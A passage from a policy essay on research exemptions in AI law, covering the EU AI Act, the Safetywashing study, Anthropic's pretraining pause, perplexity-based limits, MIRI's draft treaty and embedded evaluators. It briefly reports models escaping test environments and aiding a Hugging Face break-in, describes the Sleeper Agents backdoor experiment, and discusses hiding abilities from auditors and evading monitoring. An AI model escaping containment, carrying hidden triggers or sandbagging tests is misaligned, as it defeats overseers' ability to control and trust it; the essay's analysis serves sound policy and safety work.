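A company might also claim the exemption for a project because its research staff work on it. Commentators have accepted that work at a unit such as Google Health could sometimes count as scientific research under the EU's AI Act (Wernick and Meding, 2025, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*). That is fair to corporate scientists who do the same work as academics, but it gives the company a reason to put other projects in the same unit.

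### Products released as research previews

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted users' feedback, and began selling subscriptions the following February. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, as a research preview for customers paying $200 a month. Companies put this label on public products, but neither launch is evidence that OpenAI was evading a rule. The label also gives users an honest warning that a product is unfinished.

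In the EU the label would achieve little, because even a free commercial release counts as placing a model on the market. The American state laws leave more room because they exempt sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation. A company could argue that a public preview is mainly an evaluation, since every user complaint provides data about the model. Nobody has tested this argument. It would be as weak as the peptide sellers' disclaimers if the company sold the model for office work, but much stronger for a free preview with a few hundred chosen testers.

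### Exempt work that a company then uses

A transfer of this kind has already happened under European copyright law. A 2019 directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to do text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Copyright owners cannot opt out of this. Companies may also mine works, unless the owner has reserved the right. An organisation does not qualify for the research exception if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

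In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.85 billion images with text descriptions. LAION had downloaded the images to check that the descriptions matched them. Stability AI, which had sponsored the project, also supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of the dataset. The company sold a service based on Stable Diffusion. LAION had advised against using the dataset for finished industrial products.

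The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for copying one of his pictures. The regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It held that assembling a dataset can be scientific research even if it yields knowledge only later, and that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away. Companies' use of the dataset did not change that. The court found that Kneschke had not shown that any company had both the influence over LAION and the preferential access that would have disqualified it from the exemption. A higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025.

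It would be unfair to call LAION a front. It published the dataset for everyone, and in 2023 outside researchers found links to illegal material in it, which they could not have done with a company's private collection. But the case shows that checking the exempt body does little to control how the data is used afterward. The directive's test would catch a company that controlled a nonprofit and saw its results first, but not one that waited for the results to be published.

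The same arrangement is only a possibility under the AI Act, and it would probably benefit companies less, because a company that markets a university's model under its own name generally takes on a provider's duties for it. Wernick and Meding still see a risk that companies developing commercial systems could publish them as research to avoid their obligations.

### Capability work presented as safety research

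Safety research can make a model more capable, and greater capability can raise a model's scores on safety tests even without any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how capability relates to those scores. They used "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances.

They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula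 is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100 per cent, and unrelated ones give a figure near zero.

Scores on MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades the answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, the figure was 62.1 per cent. The correlations with training computation were almost the same. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so these two tests, which developers used as measures of alignment with human preferences, were about as closely related to general capability as another capability test would be. A company could have raised its alignment score by training a bigger model.

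The study does not show that any company meant to mislead. A high correlation also does not prove that the improvement in safety is unreal, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same model could do more harm in the wrong hands. Supporters of alignment research can also make a good defence of the research, though not of the tests, by replying that the tests measure helpfulness, while their own concern is whether a capable model will pursue the right goals in unfamiliar situations.

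The figures describe models that are long out of date, and researchers have since tried to build better tests. In 2025 Ren and several co-authors of the earlier study introduced MASK, which measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. Larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty, so a company could not improve its honesty score just by training a bigger model.

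Some work is both safety research and product development. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment researchers used human feedback to train a model to follow instructions. It had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), yet people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same approach later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. An exemption for "safety research" would have covered this work without anyone mislabelling it, even though it was one of the most commercially valuable advances of the period. Using such an exemption as cover for ordinary product work is still hypothetical, partly because current laws contain no broad exemption of that kind.

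### How a model can do harm before release

Lighter rules for research often rest on the idea that accidents will stay inside the laboratory. This is less true of an AI agent, because testers may have to give it tools and network access to find out what it can do. They may also test it before its safeguards are finished.

OpenAI says an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that Andrš discusses. CyberScoop reports that models from several other companies also escaped internal test environments that summer.

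Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also release it or run it without the company's monitoring. It makes sense for duties to inform customers to start at release, but duties to contain a model or protect it from theft should start earlier.

### Anthropic's voluntary boundary

In November 2026 Anthropic limited its own work at the research stage in two ways. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and it adopted a waiting period before using new models to improve later ones.

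The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as writing that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay.

Starting the full training run early would clearly break this commitment. It is less clear whether Anthropic would break it by training a model a tenth of the size to test the same design, or by giving an existing model several more weeks of training. Nothing in the public wording specifies how large an experiment can be before it counts as pretraining the next model. A limit on computation would settle most such cases.

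A commenter on the post, Archimedes, asked how outsiders could tell the delay from a natural gap between training runs, when the company would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, "employee-like access", so they may be able to check. Even an honest pause can have little effect if most research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

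The second line is a 14-day wait, which Anthropic calls an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait that long before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

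This wait depends on a purpose test, and some uses are easier to classify than others.

| Use of the new model during the wait | Does it cross the line? |
|---|---|
| Writing training data for the next frontier model | Yes |
| Speeding up the code that runs the company's training experiments | Probably, although Amodei calls AI's past work on chip efficiency "mundane" |
| Helping safety researchers find faults in an older model | No, unless the company uses the results to make the next model more capable |
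| Taking a test of its own research ability | No, although the score may influence later designs |

The company also has to decide which models advance the frontier and when training has ended, since developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training. If each improvement is too small to count as advancing the frontier, the wait might never begin.

Even so, a waiting period is easier to check than a ban on AI that improves itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes it as a speed limit, because AI companies have used models in minor parts of their research for years and need a way to distinguish this from a model that builds its successor alone. A date and a log of who used the model would settle many questions. Companies also have little reason to cheat on a two-week wait, because mislabeling their work gains them at most 14 days. They would have more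 reason under a 90-day rule, especially if their competitors were not subject to one.

### What safety researchers and outside testers need

Safety researchers sometimes have to build a model that behaves badly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. They then applied standard safety training and found that the hidden behaviour could survive it. Because they had planted the behaviour themselves, they knew what the training was supposed to remove. If an ordinary model had shown no hidden behaviour after training, they could not have told whether the training had removed it or it had never been there.

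A rule requiring every model to pass a safety test before use would have prohibited this experiment, since the models were meant to fail. The state laws' exception for tests that provoke deception avoids a similar problem with reporting. The need for an exemption is strongest where the model is small and isolated. Researchers could learn more from a deliberately deceptive version of a company's most capable model, but it would also be more dangerous if it escaped.

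Outside testers need protection from companies as well as from regulators, since a company may suspend or sue someone whose tests break its terms of service. Without that protection, companies can largely choose who tests their products. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A malicious user could claim to be a researcher, so such a promise needs conditions on conduct like those in the copyright exemption for security research.

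### Academic work that the EU Act may already cover

Many academics publish a model or demonstration alongside a paper, and major conferences encourage them to. Wernick and Meding argue that this can bring ordinary research under the AI Act. The exemption for science in Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and uploading a model to a public website may count as placing it on the market. The exemption for product development in Article 2(8) also ends once a system is placed on the market.

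Suppose a university group builds a system that decides which applicants a college should admit, and puts a working version online. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas. If the Act applies, the group must maintain a risk management system for as long as the software is available, record how it chose its data, and test the software for accuracy and security. It may also have to register the system. A large company has lawyers and compliance staff for this, but a doctoral student has neither. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million.

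An open-source licence does not solve the problem, because the open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems. Wernick and Meding also think that research on prohibited uses, such as certain kinds of emotion recognition, could create liability even if it stays in the laboratory. This argument is less convincing, because Article 2(6) exempts qualifying research from the whole regulation, including its prohibitions.

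The main counterargument is that academics place nothing on the market because they are not engaged in commercial activity. Wernick and Meding reply that EU product law interprets "commercial activity" broadly and can include nonprofits. Officials consider how regularly someone supplies a product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions, and they do not normally count occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists. On those criteria, a student who uploads one model seems fairly safe, but a laboratory that releases a new version every few months with a company's support has more reason to worry. The paper cites no case of a regulator penalising a researcher, but the uncertainty alone could lead a cautious university to tell its staff not to publish.

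A version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, includes a guide to help researchers work out whether they have to comply with the Act.

Wernick and Meding want the EU to confirm that researchers are free to publish, and to give public research institutions the same help with compliance as small businesses. Until then, they advise academics to publish a model rather than a complete system, state that it is solely for scientific research, and restrict access to people who agree to use it that way. These steps would give an honest laboratory some protection, but a company could copy the disclaimer word for word, as peptide sellers copied "research use only". Wernick and Meding recognise this and say that developers of commercial products should not be able to rely on such disclaimers. A regulator would therefore have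 to check who downloads the model, what they do with it and whether anyone is selling it.

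## A draft exemption for frontier AI research, tested against past abuses

Anyone can copy a disclaimer, so an exemption that is harder to abuse would have to rest on facts that someone other than the developer can check. The draft below is an inference from the earlier cases, and no legislature or institute has proposed it. Its numbers are placeholders for testing the draft on hypothetical projects.

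The draft assumes a stricter law than any now in force, under which a developer needs a regulator's approval before it trains or uses an advanced general-purpose model. The exemption would let some research start without that approval.

| Clause | What it would require | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Listed activities | The work appears on a published list: studying how a model reaches its answers, testing it for dangerous abilities, planting a fault to study it, or testing safeguards. "Science" and "safety" are not on the list. | Japan's whaling, which counted broadly as scientific research |
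| 2. Limit | A project above 10²⁶ training operations, or above a set score on capability tests, needs the classifier's approval. | The chemical weapons treaty's tiers |
| 3. Use | Nobody sells the model or its output, uses it for everyday work, or uses it to help build another model. | Dutch pulse trawlers |
| 4. Containment | Developers isolate the model, protect its weights, monitor it and report accidents, whatever the purpose. | The Hugging Face break-in |
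| 5. Registration | Before starting, the developer files its question, methods, computation and list of users, and names a responsible person. | The iron release off Haida Gwaii |
| 6. Classifier | A public body that neither funds the work nor depends on the applicant decides high-risk cases. | The EcoHealth grant |
| 7. Audit | Each year the regulator examines a random sample of at least 10 per cent of claims that a project needs no review. | UK research tax claims |
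| 8. Expiry | The exemption ends after two years unless the developer shows why the research needs longer. | The spaceflight learning period |
| 9. Exit | If the model changes hands or goes into wider use, ordinary law applies to whoever has it, and its past training counts as theirs. | New York's deleted transfer clause |

Below the limit, a developer could start two weeks after registering unless the regulator objected. Above it, the developer would have to wait for the classifier. The size of an adjusted model would include its original training, so a company could not present a small change to its best model as a small project.

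A list of activities will go out of date, and a researcher with an unforeseen idea would have to request an addition or seek ordinary approval. Applying the list would also still take judgement, since "testing safeguards" can be interpreted broadly. The classifier would therefore also assess, as in the whaling case, whether the research needs a model this large. The developer would have to prove that it qualifies, and the regulator would use the deterrence formula to set penalties that account for the audit rate.

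Small academic projects would get a light tier. As soon as it filed a one-page form, a university group could use up to 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the main limit. If it worked on a publicly downloadable model, only the computation it added would count toward its limit. It could publish its code and models, which would settle the worry about academic publication under the EU's AI Act. Renewal would take a short declaration, and a group could correct an honest mistake before facing any fine. Projects that shared a model and a funder would count as one project, which would avoid the gap that the chemical treaty leaves for small laboratories.

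### The limit is the hardest clause

A limit on computation is easy to state, but it permits more capable models as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then three years from now a developer could achieve with 10²⁶ operations what takes eight times as many today. A limit on ability would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to choose how to measure ability, and a developer seeking the exemption would benefit from making its model look weak.

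OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved. The limits would use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure of capability.

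A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" in a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's own scale.

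Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula is 1,000 for both, but the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600. Their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.63, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which would make its models look closer to a limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference.

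Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal was a starting point for talks, and OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported two examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost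 the same pretraining score, but o1 scored 142.5 on a measure of general capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but was less capable, at 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also argued that a company could game the measure with almost no downside, by changing its training to worsen the score without making the model worse. Limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions.

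OpenAI's data support the point about later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, despite coming almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how such a limit could be gamed. A very capable model could assign zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, and a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a company could also change how it divides text into tokens or add unusual training data, and it might be unclear whether this was gaming. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and try to bring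 out abilities that the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because a flawed standard can improve once companies have accepted it.

Perplexity seems worth recording in a registration, since a sudden change would prompt questions, but it seems too weak a measure to decide who gets the exemption. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The draft's capability score would have to cover all three, and testers from outside the company would have to try to get the model's best performance.

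### Small experiments and the case for restricting subjects

Limits on model size don't address small experiments that yield large advances. A team might use 10²³ operations to find a method that halves the computation needed to reach a given ability. The method would be worth as much as doubling the company's computers when applied to a run a thousand times larger. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies are allowed to keep improving their methods while a limit restricts their models, unused advances pile up. Someone could steal them, or a company could catch up very quickly once the limit loosened.

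The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to address this. *Article IV* sorts training runs into three tiers by the number of operations they use. Anyone may train freely below 10²² operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the government must first send a new international agency the training code and let the agency's staff see the data. The run may proceed if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. Training above 10²⁴, a hundredth of the American states' threshold, is banned, and so is any later training stage above 10²³. The agency's council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as safety evaluations or medical technology.

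*Article VIII* then restricts research by subject, whatever its size. The subjects are better methods for frontier models, training spread over many sites or suited to consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The agency classes such research as "Controlled", which it monitors, or "Banned", which nobody may fund, teach or publish. *Article IX* requires each country to punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The agency could interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

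This would catch the small experiment that the draft exemption misses, but it would also cover much more. A restriction on anything that improves the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" could reach a student who makes a program run faster. It could also reach safety research, since training models with human feedback made them both better behaved and more useful. The treaty's notes acknowledge a free-speech problem in the United States, where the government tried in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such knowledge can be legally secret from the moment it is created.

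Tracking scientists' movements would also drive some of them away from neighbouring fields that the treaty means to leave alone. It may also be becoming less useful as a check, because AI models now do part of the research and tracking people doesn't cover that work. The draft exemption is narrower. It leaves work on training methods off its list of exempt research, so companies need ordinary approval for it, but it lets small academic groups publish what they come across. This allowance leaves a gap, but closing it would mean policing ideas.

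### Who could check

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

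The access has produced a second opinion on how a company classifies its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can check little of the reasoning in the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. A lighter review from two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions, although Anthropic could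 have vetoed the entire review at the time. METR had then seen only the company's internal risk report. Deeper access seems to expose reviewers to more secrets, so the public can read less of their work.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week pilot whose staff OpenAI must approve. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms for METR, which will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it.

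| Assessor | May see | May publish | Company may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive unpublished data | Its conclusions, without a veto | Publication of sensitive evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; monitoring records | Two reports, using what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Attestations; publication of confidential evidence |
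| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw reasoning; selected tests | Results on released models only | Any further access; publication of non-public information |

In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who approach it without prior approval. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December the limits looked serious enough that Apollo might be unable to reach a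 definite finding.

Transluce's terms would be the worst fit for policing a research exemption, because such an exemption covers unreleased models. Its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read it, but no regulator will. Yet checks have to cover models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

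Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's later disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence that it can be independent, but it still has no legal right of access. The draft exemption would give assessors that right. The regulator would assign them, pay them from a levy on all developers, and receive their reports without redactions.

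### Three applications

Suppose a university group wants to study how a downloadable model stores facts. It will train 40 small models with planted errors, using 10²¹ operations each, or 4 × 10²² in total. This is well within the light tier, so the group files its form and starts that day. MIRI's treaty would also allow training runs of this size. Eight months later, the group finds that the same technique makes training cheaper. The draft allows it to publish this finding, and companies will use it, whereas *Article VIII* might forbid publication. If a company then invites the group to repeat the study on its unreleased frontier model, the project leaves the light tier, and the company has to register it and wait for the classifier.

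A company applies to exempt an internal research agent, saying it will use the agent to study "how AI performs scientific work". The agent runs on an unreleased model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and 400 engineers will use it to write code and plan experiments for the next model. The application fails because of how the company will use the agent, so the classifier does not need to decide whether the company's interest in science is sincere.

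The company comes back with a smaller plan. Ten researchers will test the agent for three months on isolated computers to find out how dangerous its research ability is. That is a listed activity, but a good test of research ability produces research, and the company might keep the results. The classifier could approve the plan on the condition that the test uses problems the company has already solved but not published, so that the agent's answers show its ability without giving the company anything new. It would also ask for a log of users. If the log shows that 60 people have accounts by the fourth month, the test has become ordinary use and the exemption ends.

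The hardest application to classify is for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, described as a study of whether safety training still works in larger models. The question is a good one, but the run is also about the size of the company's next product. The classifier would ask why the company could not answer the question with a series of smaller models or an existing large one. The company might reply, perhaps correctly, that some faults appear only at the new size.

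If the classifier accepts that, the company may train the model but never sell it or use it in its other work. Many companies would then withdraw, since few would pay for such a run without a product at the end. An honest company might withdraw too, because it has to cover its costs, so withdrawal would not prove that the safety study was a pretext. The company could seek ordinary approval and do the same study on a model it meant to sell, subject to the full safety duties. The draft would not let it train under the exemption and apply for commercial approval afterwards, since that would turn the exemption into a head start. As a result, some worthwhile safety research would probably never happen unless a government paid for it.

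### Where the draft fails

Registration does nothing about people who never register, as the Haida Gwaii release and the Titan showed. Firms that rent out computers could ask for a registration number before a large run, but the biggest AI companies own or control much of their computing, so they would be checking their own registration. The random audits would also miss unregistered runs. An employee is more likely than an inspector to expose a secret run, so the draft would need strong protection for whistleblowers.

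Reviewers may also come to share the outlook of the companies they review. Most people who understand frontier models work for AI companies, used to, or could get a job at one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's AI law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls for a stronger supply of outside evaluators. By the time it came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had gone to the state's emergency services office, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is and don't suggest bad faith. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A law could require both, though long cooling-off periods would shrink the pool of reviewers further. Paying reviewers from a levy removes one source of pressure, but they may still hope for a better-paid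 job at an AI company.

A company could also move the work abroad. Planktos considered using a foreign-flagged ship to spread its iron, and moving a training run may take little more than a contract with a data centre in another country. The law could require approval for any model that a company sells or uses at home, even if it trained the model abroad. That would not stop a foreign laboratory from discovering a better method and sending it back in a short document. MIRI's treaty deals with relocation better than a national law can, but only among countries that join. A government that wants the research can stay out, or leave as Japan did over whaling.
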